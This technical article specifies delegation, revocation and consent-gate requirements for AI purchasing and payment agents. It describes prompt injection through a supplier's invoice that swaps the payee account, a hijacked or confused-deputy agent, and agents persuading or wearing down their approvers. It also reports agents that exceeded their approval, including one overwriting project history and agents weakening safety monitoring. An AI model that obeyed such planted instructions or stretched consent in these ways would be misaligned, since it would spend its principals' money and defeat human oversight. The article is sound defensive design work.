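Here `iss` is the issuer, `aud` the audience, `sub` the company and `exp` the expiry time (14:10 UTC, in seconds since 1970). The outer `act` identifies the agent acting now, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. Under RFC 8693, a service may base its decision on the subject and the current actor, while earlier actors are for information only. The provider therefore cannot treat the inner entry, which only the approval service vouches for, as proof that the purchasing agent did anything.

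Token exchange does not necessarily reduce authority. *Agent-to-Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman and Lombardo, 2026), a draft on securing agents with existing standards, notes that when an agent exchanges a token at an authorisation server, the exchange can narrow, change or translate the scope and can extend the time limit. It can also switch from delegation, where the token identifies both parties, to impersonation, where it identifies only the party the agent acts for. A requirement to "use RFC 8693" would therefore allow a token that lasts longer than the one before it and does not identify the settlement agent.

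The `cnf` field ties the token to a key. Under RFC 9449, known as DPoP, the sender signs a proof for each request with a private key, and the service checks the proof against the key hash in the token. Someone who copies the token from a log cannot use it without the key, but a hijacked settlement agent has both and can still use the token. MCP's core rules use bearer tokens, which need no such proof.

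### The narrowing rule

Think of an agent's authority as the set of actions it may carry out, where each action has an operation, a service, a payee, an amount and a time. If *A*ₙ is the authority at hop *n*, the rule for the next hop is

*A*ₙ₊₁ ⊆ *A*ₙ

In words, an agent may pass on all or part of its authority for the task and nothing more. It follows that no agent, however far down the chain, has authority for the task that the company did not give to the first one. In the pump purchase, the manager makes the grant at 13:00 UTC, and it might divide like this:

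| Holder | Operations | Amount and payee | Expires (UTC) | May pass it on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Search, request quotes, accept a quote, pay | €2,000 in total, to any approved supplier | 17:00 | Yes |
| Research sub-agent | Search | No payments | 13:30 | No |
| Settlement agent | Pay | €1,840 to one supplier, for quote Q-2291 | 14:10 | No |

Suppose the settlement agent requests €1,940. Both the company's overall limit and the purchasing agent's limit allow this, so checking the request against the original grant or the previous hop's authority would not block it. The request exceeds only the settlement agent's own limit of €1,840. The payment tool therefore has to check each request against the limits in the token, and the issuer has to check each new token against the previous one.

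The rule does not stop an agent from granting more than its budget in total. The purchasing agent could give €1,840 of authority to the settlement agent and another €1,840 to a second agent. Each grant fits within €2,000, but together they come to €3,680. To prevent this, either the issuer must subtract each grant from the remaining budget, which would leave €160 after the first, or the party that sees every payment must keep a running total. An authorisation server that narrows tokens one at a time does not automatically do either.

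Justin Richer raised another complication at the July meeting on agent protocols. According to the IETF minutes, he said that narrowing often means expanding rights within a limited scope. For example, the settlement agent can log in to the accounting firm's payment software, but the purchasing agent cannot. The rule still holds if it covers only authority that comes from the company. The settlement agent then needs both its own access to the software and the company's permission for this particular payment.

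A requirement on the issuer could read:

> **DEL-1.** When asked to exchange a token for one that another agent will use, the approval service MUST verify that the presented token permits its holder to pass authority on; that the requested operations, services, payees and amounts are within those of the presented token; that the requested amount does not exceed the part of the budget not yet granted; and that the new token will expire no later than the presented one. If a check fails or the service cannot complete it, the service MUST NOT issue a token and MUST return an error identifying the check.

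A tester can ask for a payee outside the approved list, an expiry time of 17:01, or two grants of €1,840 in a row. The tester should also have the settlement agent try to pass on its authority.

### If the company's identity is lost

Suppose the accounting firm uses a single token in the settlement agent's name for all its clients. The payment provider knows that a genuine agent of the accounting firm is asking to pay €1,940, but it cannot tell whose money the agent is entitled to spend. The request may include a field naming the company, but the settlement agent filled it in, so it does not prove that the company authorised the payment.

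Without that knowledge, the provider also cannot tell which limit applies. If another client, a hospital, allows payments of up to €50,000, the settlement agent's token has to permit at least that much, and €1,940 for a pump looks harmless. A planted instruction in the pump supplier's invoice could make the settlement agent a confused deputy that pays from the hospital's account. If one client withdrew permission, the provider could not stop the agent from acting for that client without cutting off all the others.

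> **DEL-2.** On receiving a payment request from an agent, the payment provider's tool MUST verify that the token identifies both the customer whose account the payment will debit and the agent that sent the request. If either is missing or does not match the request, the tool MUST NOT make the payment.

### The chain requirements in Reddy and colleagues' draft

Reddy and colleagues address delegated authority in six of their numbered requirements. B3-1 applies the narrowing rule to the sender by forbidding a delegating agent to present a credential that exceeds the one it received. A hijacked agent will ignore that rule, so B3-12 lets the receiver check that its authority does not exceed what the previous hop received. B3-11 lets the receiver detect and reject a chain that loops back on itself, for example because the receiver's own identifier is already in it. Otherwise, two agents could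 keep delegating the same task to each other and running up costs.

The other three deal with the origin of authority. B3-2 keeps the identity of whoever first authorised the task available to every agent in the chain. B3-3 calls for credentials that carry the original limits across all hops and that each receiver can trace back cryptographically. Under B3-4, an agent's authority must come from the authorisation that the initiating agent issued, not from the identity or powers of an intermediate agent. This would rule out the accounting firm's shared token.

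Reddy and colleagues define the initiating agent as the one that receives the first request and delegates parts of it. In the pump purchase, this is the purchasing agent. If hijacked, that agent could satisfy the literal wording of B3-4 with authority it made up. A use case should therefore name the company, or its approval service, as the source of authority.

B3-3 also requires each receiver to verify that the delegating agent issued the credential. A chain of signatures, in which every agent signs what it passes on, could meet this requirement literally. In OAuth's token exchange, the authorisation server issues the credential, so the exchange meets B3-3 only if the writer accepts an issuer that acts for the delegating agent.

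Finally, to compare its authority with that of the previous hop, as B3-12 requires, the receiver may need to see the previous hop's limits. The settlement agent would then learn that the company was willing to spend €2,000. The approval service can avoid this by making the comparison itself and signing only the result, as in DEL-1, but then everyone has to trust that service. Reddy and colleagues leave the choice to the IETF's OAuth and WIMSE groups, to which they assign all six requirements.

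### How long a withdrawn right survives

The manager may cancel the purchase, or the company may discover that an attacker controls an agent. Reddy and colleagues list three requirements for such cases. CMN-8 requires a way to verify, at the time of use, that an agent's authentication credentials are still valid. CMN-9 requires a signal that a credential is revoked or otherwise invalid. Valid credentials establish an agent's identity, but the agent may still have lost its permission. CMN-10 requires the withdrawal of permission to spread along the chain so that affected agents stop acting.

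None of the three sets a time limit, but it is easy to calculate how long a withdrawn right remains usable. If a service checks only the token, the right remains usable until the token expires. For a token with lifetime *L*, that is at most *L*, and *L*/2 on average if withdrawal is equally likely at any moment. If the service instead asks the issuer whether the token is still active, a live check that RFC 7662 standardises, the right remains usable only as long as the service relies on an old answer. The table assumes an agent that sends one request a second around the clock and a live check that takes a tenth of a second.

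| Method | Longest survival | Average survival | Requests still possible, at most | Messages to the issuer per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token valid for 24 hours | 24 hours | 12 hours | 86,400 | 1 |
| Token valid for 1 hour | 1 hour | 30 minutes | 3,600 | 24 |
| Token valid for 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 300 | 288 |
| Live check, answer reused for 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 30 seconds | 60 | 1,440 |
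| Live check on every request | 0.1 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds | 1 | 86,400 |

A live check is much faster but requires the issuer to be available all the time. If the issuer is down, the service has to refuse requests or risk accepting a token it can't check. The issuer also learns about every use of the token.

A chain can lengthen the delay. Suppose three companies in a chain each run an authorisation server that issues one-hour tokens, and the second and third servers do not learn of the withdrawal. Just before its token expires, an agent could exchange it for a new one at the second server, then do the same at the third. The right would last for almost three hours. DEL-1's rule that a new token may not expire later than the old one would limit this to one hour.

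Kasselman and Lombardo treat short-lived credentials as an alternative to explicit revocation. Hardt (2026) uses both in *AAuth Protocol*, a proposed replacement for OAuth between agents and services. When someone withdraws a right, the server that issued the tokens notifies the services that hold them, and those services pass the notice on. However, a service does not have to provide an address for such notices, and it may be unreachable when one is sent. In either case, the token remains usable until it expires, which takes one hour for tokens that grant access and 24 hours for a token that an agent presents directly to a service to prove its identity. Hardt advises anyone who needs immediate termination to issue shorter-lived tokens instead of relying on notices to reach every holder.

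At the July meeting, Pamela Dingle pointed out that starting a session is easy and revoking it is hard, especially if the agent is no longer available. CMN-10 has a related problem because it relies on the affected agents to stop, which a hijacked one will not do. It is safer to put the duty on the service:

> **REV-1.** Starting 60 seconds after the approval service records that an authorisation has been withdrawn, the payment provider's tool MUST refuse every payment request that relies on that authorisation, including requests from agents further down the chain. If the tool cannot determine whether the authorisation is still valid, it MUST refuse the payment.

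The 60-second limit is a business decision that depends on how much damage a token could allow in that time. A token for one payment of €1,840 to a known supplier allows little damage even in an hour if the tool accepts it only once, but a token for any payment up to €50,000 can allow a great deal in a minute. To test the limit, a tester withdraws an authorisation, keeps sending requests and records when the last one succeeds, then repeats the test with the approval service disconnected.

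### Deciding each call at run time

Even with a narrow token, some conditions can only be checked when the agent makes the call, such as whether it has already spent its daily allowance. Fatmi's system, which uses a signed permit for each action, makes its decision at that point. So does the Open Agent Passport, which *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents as an open specification.

The passport is a signed credential that lists what an agent may do and its limits, for instance $5,000 per payment and $25,000 per day. Before each tool call runs, software around the model checks that the passport is active and includes the requested capability, that a policy exists for that capability, that the agent's identity has passed enough checks, and that the parameters break no rule in the policy. If any of these conditions fails, the software refuses the call. No AI model is involved in the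 decision, so persuading the model does not change it. Each decision produces a signed log entry. Over 1,000 requests, the median decision took 53 milliseconds on the vendor's servers, excluding the network trip to reach them.

Uchibeke tested the system with a public game in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. With a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. With a restrictive policy, none of 879 did, and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. The comparison is less informative than it looks because Uchibeke describes the restrictive policy as having zero capabilities and a $0 limit, which would block every transfer, including legitimate ones. (Elsewhere in the paper, the same policy permits transfers to listed recipients.) The players also chose which level to attack, and Uchibeke founded the company that makes the system. The result does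 show that a persuaded model could not get past the check. The game did not measure how many legitimate payments a useful policy lets through, which a company would also want to know.

Uchibeke acknowledges two gaps in how the design handles chains of agents. Version 1.0 does not define how one agent passes narrower authority to another. It also checks each call separately, so an agent could split a forbidden payment into several permitted ones, which is the budget problem again. Uchibeke plans to address both gaps in version 1.1.

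A permitted call can also give an agent new authority. Suppose the €1,840 pump comes with a free remote-monitoring account, and the supplier's agent returns a login that can change the settings of every pump in the plant. The payment was correct and the token was valid, but the purchasing agent now has a power that nobody decided to give it. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that quarantines whatever an agent acquires and uses the provider's records to establish what each resource lets the agent do. The agent can use the resource only if those powers fit the limits for the whole task. It never receives the login, only a reference that it can use through a controlled intermediary.

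Those limits can cover combinations of permissions. A task might allow an agent to read sensitive data or publish externally, but not both. Checking each permission separately would miss a violation. The limits also apply to what exists, regardless of cost, so four free accounts under four aliases count as four. A refund does not reset the count, because the login still exists.

Zhu and Wang prove eight safety properties under stated assumptions. In tests of the rules, the system accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They also connected the system to MCP and to Docker, a tool for running programs in separate containers. Both harmless cases finished, and none of the 16 unsafe ones started a container without permission. Zhu and Wang prepared these small sets of cases themselves, so the results are better evidence that the rules work as designed than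 that the list of dangers is complete. The proofs assume that every acquisition and every later use goes through the intermediary. They no longer apply if the supplier emails the login to the manager, who pastes it into the agent's instructions.

### The dispute over OAuth

Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, thinks OAuth is the wrong foundation for agents. It was meant for applications that a developer registers in advance with a known service, whereas agents discover services as they work and may need new permissions long after the user has gone. He objects that each OAuth server gives an application a different identifier, that anyone who steals a bearer token can use it, that the service never proves its identity during authorisation, and that OAuth has no way to state a task's purpose. He cites MCP as evidence that OAuth works for the first call but not for what agents need afterwards.

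In AAuth, every running agent has its own key and signs every request. A service that needs more than identity signs a description of the access it requires, so an attacker cannot substitute another service during authorisation. The user or company chooses a "person server", which handles consent and keeps the records. An agent may have sub-agents, but sub-agents may not have their own, and the parent obtains all their tokens. The tokens that grant access show the service which person or company the agent acts for, the information B3-2 is meant to preserve. They do not show that a sub-agent is acting for a parent agent, but the person server records that relationship.

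Defenders of OAuth say the existing parts are enough. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) argues that long-running tasks and chains of trust are familiar from company systems, and that the July changes to MCP apply established practice without a new model. Kasselman and Lombardo's January draft treats an agent as another piece of software that needs an identity, and combines OAuth with WIMSE. The draft predates the July changes and does not respond to Hardt. At the IETF meeting, Kathleen Moriarty noted in the chat that people had found that OAuth did not fit, while Suresh Krishnan expected the OAuth group to work on what agents are allowed to do.

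Hardt's complaint about identifiers fits earlier versions of MCP better than the July one, which prefers a web address that works at every server and keeps the older registration method only for compatibility. But as Dissanayaka notes, that address identifies the application without authenticating a particular running agent. If a company runs fifty copies of its purchasing agent and an attacker takes over one, nobody can use the address to tell which copy it is. Hardt is right that stolen tokens are a weakness of MCP's core rules, but DPoP addresses this within OAuth, and he recommends it for systems that already use OAuth.

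The disagreement about purpose is harder to settle. Hardt argues that the structured descriptions in RFC 9396 work within one service but not across thousands, because everybody would have to agree on types and fields for everything an agent might do. He instead proposes "missions", in which the agent describes the task in ordinary language, the person approves the description, and the person server compares each later request with it. *AAuth-Mission* (2026), an exploratory IETF draft, traces the idea to a military doctrine in which commanders give their units an objective. No list of permitted fields can determine whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip, to use Hardt's example.

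However, an AI model may make that judgement on the person's behalf, and a planted instruction could mislead that model as easily as it misleads the agent. A tester also could not say in advance which requests the model should refuse. Hardt limits the danger by making the mission an extra restriction. Services still enforce their own fixed rules, which a misjudged mission cannot override. At the July meeting, Ted Hardie argued that a token linking a request to a mission differs from one that authorises an action, and that the two should be kept explicitly separate. George Fletcher mentioned a similar proposal by Karl McGuinness, "mission-bound authorization", and found the overlap unclear.

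A use case can set requirements without choosing between specifications. For example, both DPoP and AAuth can meet the requirement "The tool MUST reject a token unless the sender proves possession of its key". The pump payment needs four fields that the company and the provider can quickly agree on, so RFC 9396 suits it well. If the instruction were to keep the plant's pumps running all year, nobody could list the payments in advance, but a reviewer could judge them against a mission. Each payment would still need its own authorisation, and the use case should state that a reference to the mission is not enough to release money.

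## Specifying when an agent must stop and ask

The settlement agent's token permits one payment of €1,840 to one supplier, but it does not show that anyone at the company reviewed the payment. The approval service may have issued the token automatically because the amount was below the €2,000 limit, and a hijacked purchasing agent may have supplied the payee's account. A valid token establishes what its holder may do, whereas consent is an authorised party's decision that a particular action should go ahead. A use case that needs consent must specify a consent gate, a point at which the system blocks an action until an authorised party approves that specific action.

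The opposite mistake is to treat a click as authorisation. If the manager clicks "yes" in the agent application, the payment provider has no way of knowing. The IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), an Internet-Draft on how agents obtain permission, says that an agent must not treat such a click as sufficient and should turn it into a grant that other parties can verify, issued by the authorisation server. One way to do this is CIBA, an OpenID protocol in which the server sends a notification to the user's phone and the user answers there, outside the agent's reach. *AI-Auth* adds that CIBA does not fit well when an agent needs an answer in the middle of a task, which is when agents usually need one.

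### Which actions need a gate

Schott and colleagues mention consent gates before "sensitive operations" but do not define "sensitive". A tester cannot check a requirement that uses the word, so the use case should list the operations that require consent. There are four reasons to include an operation.

| Reason for a gate | Example from the pump purchase |
|---|---|
| The company cannot undo it. | Accepting the quote, which commits the company to buy |
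| It is costly. | Paying €1,840 |
| It discloses something. | Sending a supplier the drawings of the pump room |
| It goes beyond the plan. | Accepting the supplier's free remote-monitoring account |

Searching a catalogue or reading a data sheet needs no approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar division in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent may read files freely, and it may edit files inside the project because version control can restore them. Most other actions go to an automated check with more than twenty rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, crossing a trust boundary, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work.

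A simple list could easily miss one of Anthropic's examples. A user told the agent to cancel a job, and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. The user had asked for that operation, but the agent had guessed the target, which might have belonged to someone else. A gate should therefore also apply when the agent has filled in an important detail that nobody gave it, such as the payee's account number.

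The company also has to decide what applies the list. The agent and the tool are both poor choices. The agent may be hijacked, and Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) warns developers not to trust a tool's description of its own behaviour unless the description comes from a trusted server. The company's gateway or approval service can apply the list instead, and it should gate any operation that it does not recognise. When it stops a request, it should tell the agent why. Reddy and colleagues ask for a separate error type for requests refused because of unintended or irreversible side effects (B5-1), so that the agent does not mistake the refusal for a missing permission and try to get a token with broader permissions.

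### Who may approve, and what they see

In the draft by Reddy and colleagues, an agent at an authorisation checkpoint asks its orchestrator for approval, and the orchestrator may answer under a policy, as in the chair order. For the pump, the settlement agent asks the purchasing agent, which has spent the past hour reading text from suppliers. If one of those suppliers has hijacked the purchasing agent, it will approve whatever that supplier wants.

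The use case should therefore name an approver outside the chain of agents, such as the maintenance manager for payments up to €2,000 and the finance director for larger ones. The agents can still relay the approval request, provided that they cannot answer it themselves.

Delegation can also make an action look approved when it is not. In Claude Code, an orchestrator's instruction to a sub-agent appears where the user's instruction normally would, so every task the sub-agent receives looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the instruction when the orchestrator delegates, while it is still possible to see that an agent rather than the user chose the task.

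B2-2, the first of the draft's requirements for checkpoints, is that the request describe the action and its effect, so that the orchestrator has enough information to decide. "Enough information" is hard to test, and the use case should replace it with a list of fields. For the pump payment, the manager needs to see:

- the name of the account holder, and whether the company has paid this account before
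- the amount, the currency and what the money is for
- which agent is asking, and the manager's own original instruction
- whether the company could get the money back
- when the question lapses.

AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from a project that builds identity software for agents, explains that an approver needs to see both the original instruction and the specific action to judge whether the action serves the objective. But the payment provider can't check a request against the instruction, because it is written in ordinary prose.

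The list leaves out the agent's own argument for the payment. Anthropic removes the agent's messages from what its automated check reads, because the agent might otherwise persuade the check that the user had already agreed. A busy manager could be persuaded in the same way. The approval service should write the description itself, from the fields it will later sign. If the agent's explanation appears at all, the screen should label it as the agent's.

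### Which answers are possible, and what silence means

Under B2-3, the possible answers include at least approve, deny, and approve with modified parameters. A denial has to come back as an explicit error, because otherwise an agent could mistake it for a network fault and try again.

The use case should list the fields that an approver may change when choosing "approve with changes". The manager can decide which of the company's accounts to debit, because that concerns only the company. She cannot reduce the payment to €1,700, because the supplier has quoted €1,840 and has not agreed to anything else. Changing the amount requires a new quote and then a new request.

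A protocol should also limit how often an agent may ask again after a denial, since a person who keeps getting rephrased requests may eventually approve one out of fatigue. When Claude Code's automated check blocks an action, the agent may look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Anthropic's software stops the agent and refers the matter to a person. If no person is available, it ends the process.

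B2-4 requires the protocol to support a timeout for unanswered requests, after which the agent treats the request as unresolved and halts the affected subtask. The draft doesn't specify the length of the timeout, so it must be set for the use case. The company can then put the question to somebody else while the rest of the task continues. For instance, the research sub-agent might go on comparing pumps.

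If the manager doesn't answer, the agent's request should go to a named deputy, even when delay is expensive, as when a broken pump can cost a plant money every hour. If silence counted as approval, a hijacked agent could get its way by asking at three in the morning. Late approvals should have no effect. If a request expires at 14:00 and the manager clicks "yes" at 14:20, the agent should not proceed, because the price or the plan may have changed in the meantime.

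B2-5 limits an approval to the requested action, including any changes the approver made, and excludes any different or later action. B2-6 calls for the protocol to support permission for a single operation, so that a sensitive action gets its own decision even if the agent already has broad authority. Automated systems have misjudged what an approval covers. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its automated check had let through, it found that the check had usually detected the danger but accepted consent that did not cover the action. In one case, a user asked for a tidy-up of a proposed code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

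Reddy and colleagues leave the mechanism for B2-2 to B2-6 to the IETF's OAuth and WIMSE groups. B2-5 is the hardest part, because the payment provider was not involved when the manager answered and needs a way to tell which action she approved.

### Tying the approval to one payment

At 13:40, the settlement agent is ready to pay and sends a request to the company's approval service.

```json
{
  "request_id": "apr-5521",
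  "requested_by": "settlement-agent",
  "action": {
    "operation": "pay",
    "service": "https://pay.provider.example",
    "payee": "supplier-account-88",
    "amount": "1840.00",
    "currency": "EUR",
    "quote": "Q-2291"
  },
  "effect": "Money leaves the company's account. No refund.",
  "answer_by": "2026-12-08T14:00:00Z"
}
```

The approval service looks up the account holder and the manager's original instruction in its own records and shows her the result. After she approves, the service hashes everything inside `action` and signs an answer containing the hash.

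```json
{
  "request_id": "apr-5521",
  "decision": "approve",
  "approver": "maintenance-manager",
  "action_hash": "hash-of-the-action-object",
  "valid_until": "2026-12-08T14:10:00Z",
  "signature": "signature-of-the-approval-service"
}
```

The settlement agent attaches this answer to its payment request as the signed authorisation that PAY-1 requires. The payment provider's tool checks the hash in the answer by rebuilding the `action` object from the payment request it received, hashing that object, and comparing the two hashes.

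Suppose that at 13:50 the settlement agent opens the supplier's invoice, which contains a planted line about new bank details. The agent changes the payee to account 93 and sends the request with the manager's genuine approval. The amount, quote number and signature are correct, but the new payee changes the hash, so the tool refuses to pay. If the agent also replaces the hash in the answer, the signature no longer matches. The agent can then only ask the manager for a new approval that names account 93.

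As in Fatmi's system, both sides must put the action into the same standard form before they hash it. If one writes the amount as `1840.00` and the other as `1840`, the tool refuses a legitimate payment. An outsider who sees a hash of a few predictable fields can also work out their values by trying likely amounts and payees until the hash matches. Adding a random value to the object prevents this.

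PAY-1 left open how the approval service decides what to sign. Two requirements now cover the gate.

> **GATE-1.** Before signing a payment authorisation, the approval service MUST obtain a decision on that payment from an approver whom the company has authorised for that amount. If the approver is a person, the service MUST generate the description they see from the fields that the authorisation will cover. If the approver refuses or does not answer by the deadline, the service MUST NOT sign, and MUST return an error that identifies which occurred.

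> **GATE-2.** When the payment provider's tool receives a payment request, it MUST compute the hash of the action from the request itself. It MUST NOT make the payment unless that hash equals the hash in an unexpired approval signed by the company's approval service.

The tests for PAY-1 also cover GATE-2. For GATE-1, a tester can deny a request, ignore one, answer one late, and answer one from the account of someone not authorised to approve it. The tester can also send a request whose `effect` text describes a €184 payment while the amount field contains €1,840. The manager's screen should show €1,840.

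Like PAY-1, neither requirement protects against replay.

### How A2A, MCP and AP2 handle consent

A2A and MCP both let an agent pause an action and ask. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) also specifies what a signed approval contains. Google introduced AP2 in 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication standards. The protocol has one mode for when the user is present at the time of purchase and another for when the user is absent.

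| | A2A | MCP | AP2, user present | AP2, user absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the approver sees | An explanation by the agent | A question from the server | The finished order and payment | Limits on a future order |
| What ties the answer to the action | Left to others | A digest of the request, as a recommendation | A hash of the merchant's signed order | The limits, plus a hash of the order that the agent signs |
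| What happens without an answer | The task stays paused. | The call does not finish. | No purchase | The agent may buy within the limits. |

Under A2A, an agent that needs authorisation moves its task to `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED` and normally has to explain what it needs. The client may negotiate, correct or reject the request, supply the authorisation itself, or turn to another person or service. A client working on a task for somebody else can pause that task in the same way, so the request can pass up a chain of paused tasks until it reaches a person. The credential should come back by a separate secure route so that the agents in between do not see it. When it arrives, the agent may resume at once, and the client may miss this unless it is following the task's updates.

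The current working draft, which AGNTCY quotes, leaves the scope, format, validity and withdrawal of an approval to the agent's developers, the issuer of the credential or an extension of the protocol. It forbids agents to treat the change of state as an authorisation. It also forbids anyone to assume that a credential obtained this way covers later messages in the same task, unless the developers, the issuer or an extension has provided for it.

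An A2A message has no field for the operation the sender wants, so the receiving agent infers it from free text. A company that wants to require approval for "pay" but not "search" at this point therefore has no operation name to check. AGNTCY suggests an extension in which the sender declares the operation. A hijacked sender could declare a harmless operation, so a declaration may only narrow the sender's existing permissions, and the receiver still has to check the work it actually performs. AGNTCY has also outlined an approval bound to one task and one action, but its software does not issue such approvals yet.

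The Model Context Protocol (MCP) contains both a strict principle and a fairly detailed mechanism. The principle, set out in the November 2025 specification, is that the agent application must obtain explicit consent before it invokes any tool. According to the same page, the protocol cannot enforce this. A server cannot check whether an application asked anyone for consent.

In this mechanism, a server replies that it needs input, and the client repeats its call with the answer. A server may now ask only while it is handling a request from the client, so every question traces back to something the user or the agent started (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) adds protection against switched parameters by letting the server send, along with its question, a sealed block of data that the client must return unchanged. Servers should include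 in this block the user's identity, a short expiry time, and a digest of the original call's important parameters, and should reject the repeated call if any of these does not match. If the purchasing agent called the payment tool directly over MCP, this would catch the change from account 88 to account 93.

Including these three contents is only a SHOULD, so a use case that depends on them has to make this a MUST. They protect only the question. The answer is a plain field in the repeated call (`"action": "accept"`), with no signature from the person who gave it, so a faulty or dishonest client application could fill it in without asking anyone. A payment provider that wants evidence of the manager's decision still needs something like the signed answer in GATE-2.

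AP2 supplies that evidence through signed documents called mandates. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the agent is treated as a potential attacker, which is why the rules lean so heavily on signatures. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these goods, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment side that it may pay for them. With the manager present, the purchase of the pump would go like this:

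1. The supplier signs an order for the pump at €1,840.
2. The purchasing agent drafts both mandates. Each contains a hash of the signed order.
3. A Trusted Surface shows the manager the contents. This is a screen run by ordinary software, and AP2 forbids the use of an AI model in it.
4. The manager confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, and the Trusted Surface signs both mandates.
5. The credential provider, which holds the company's payment details, checks the Payment Mandate and issues a credential for this purchase.
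6. The supplier checks the Checkout Mandate against the order it signed and starts the payment. Its payment processor makes its own check.

If the agent tries to use the Payment Mandate for a different order, the hashes do not match. AP2 also requires merchants to sign orders with a method that includes randomness, to avoid the guessable hashes described above.

If the manager will be absent, she approves limits in advance. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the agent must first state its understanding of what she wants, and she confirms this and authenticates herself. She then signs "open" mandates, which might allow the purchase of one pump of a stated model for no more than €2,000. They also contain the agent's public key, so that no other agent can use them. When the agent finds a suitable offer, it signs "closed" mandates for that order with its own key, and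 the supplier and the payment side check them against her limits. If either can't tell whether a limit is met, it can return an `unresolved_constraint` error. AP2's *Flow Examples* shows that this error brings the user back to approve the finished order.

The absent mode is less private because the credential provider must see the €2,000 limit to enforce it. When the manager is present, the provider needs to see only the €1,840. Putting the limit in the Payment Mandate, which does not go to the merchant, can keep the budget hidden from the supplier.

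In one of AP2's trust models, the key that signs for the user belongs to the agent's provider, so a valid signature shows only that the provider vouches for the user's consent. Version 0.2 also does not cover the transfer of a mandate from one shopping agent to another, so it would not by itself handle a purchasing agent that passes the payment to an accounting firm's settlement agent. Signatures are also limited in principle. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a validly signed mandate can still fail to reflect what the user wanted if someone manipulated the information that shaped it.

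AP2 is the most complete of the three for purchases. It does not help with the other gates on the company's list, such as sending out drawings. For those, A2A or MCP can carry the question, but the company has to define the approval itself.

### Consent to the other side's terms

The supplier may also consent to the use of its quote only on certain conditions, for example that the company must not show it to competitors, and the purchasing agent accepts these conditions on the company's behalf. A token's scope can authorise the agent to request quotes, but it cannot specify what the agent may do with them afterwards.

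*Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes extending A2A and MCP with three records. The supplier publishes its terms as numbered clauses in a versioned document. The agent responds by recording, for every clause, whether it understood the clause and whether it disputes it. The supplier must then block any service that depends on a disputed clause, while the rest stays available. Each time the agent acts, it also records which clause it considered, what it decided and why. Kadaboina calls this last record "proof of adherence", in contrast to the usual proof that somebody once clicked "accept". He had built a click-to-accept system at a consumer technology company, where the median user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen.

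The versioning is useful because it lets an agent detect that the supplier has changed its terms since the last order. The third record falls short of "proof", though, because the agent writes its own reasons. An agent that shows the quote to a competitor can still record that it considered the clause and complied. Kadaboina lists this reliance on self-reporting among the limits of the model. A company should treat these records as a log of what the agent claimed, and keep its own gate for terms that could cost it money.

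### Whether people read the question

Everything so far assumes that the manager reads what is on the screen. Most of the recent figures on this come from Anthropic. Its engineering post reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%.

A high rate of approval does not by itself show carelessness. If 97 of every 100 commands are harmless, a perfectly attentive user will approve 97 of them. To find out whether people notice the bad ones, one has to show them some, and Anthropic did so through a research vendor. The vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they knew to be a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no harm,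 since only the text had changed.)

The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The check blocked 800 that the testers had approved, and the testers refused six that the check had missed. Neither stopped the remaining 110. The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after they had seen fifty or more prompts.

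Anthropic published these results when it made the automated check the default in its product, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people protecting their own files or their employer's money may check more carefully. The fall from 17% to 5% may partly reflect a change in who was answering, because people who click quickly see more prompts. Even so, the results would have to be wrong by a very wide margin for the prompts to be a reliable safeguard.

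Users' choice of settings supports the same conclusion. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have at some time switched off approval prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. Yet the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude submits for approval. They may often reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, but they are evidently reading it. Plans come up less often than commands and concern something the user cares about.

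### Fewer questions, and limits set in advance

The evidence suggests that if a company gates every action, consent will become a formality, with a manager who clicks "yes" all day while the company believes a human is in control. Suppose the pump purchase involves 120 tool calls. We can compare gating every call, as MCP's principle would require, with gating only the four actions in the first table. The figures are illustrative. The last row uses rates from Anthropic's study, which come from coding and may not carry over to purchasing.

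| | Gate on all 120 calls | Gate on four calls |
|---|---|---|
| Time per question | 10 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Total time for the manager | 20 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Questions before the payment | 117 | 2 |
| Chance that she stops a bad payment | About 5% | About 17% |

Four gates take less of the manager's time and give her longer to think about each question, but 17% is still a poor rate. She might do better with two minutes than the testers did in the flow of their work, though the study provides no evidence of that. People also tire over a whole day rather than a single task. If the manager handles thirty purchases a day, four gates per purchase bring her back to 120 questions. A use case should therefore state how many questions each approver is expected to receive per day.

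Setting limits in advance reduces that number. The company could let the approval service sign routine payments without asking anyone if the supplier is approved, the account matches the one on file and the amount is under €2,000. The manager would then see only the exceptions. AP2's mode for an absent user works this way, and GATE-1 allows it because the approver need not be a person. However, a hijacked agent can do anything the limits permit. A sensible test for a limit is whether the company could bear the loss if an attacker used all of it.

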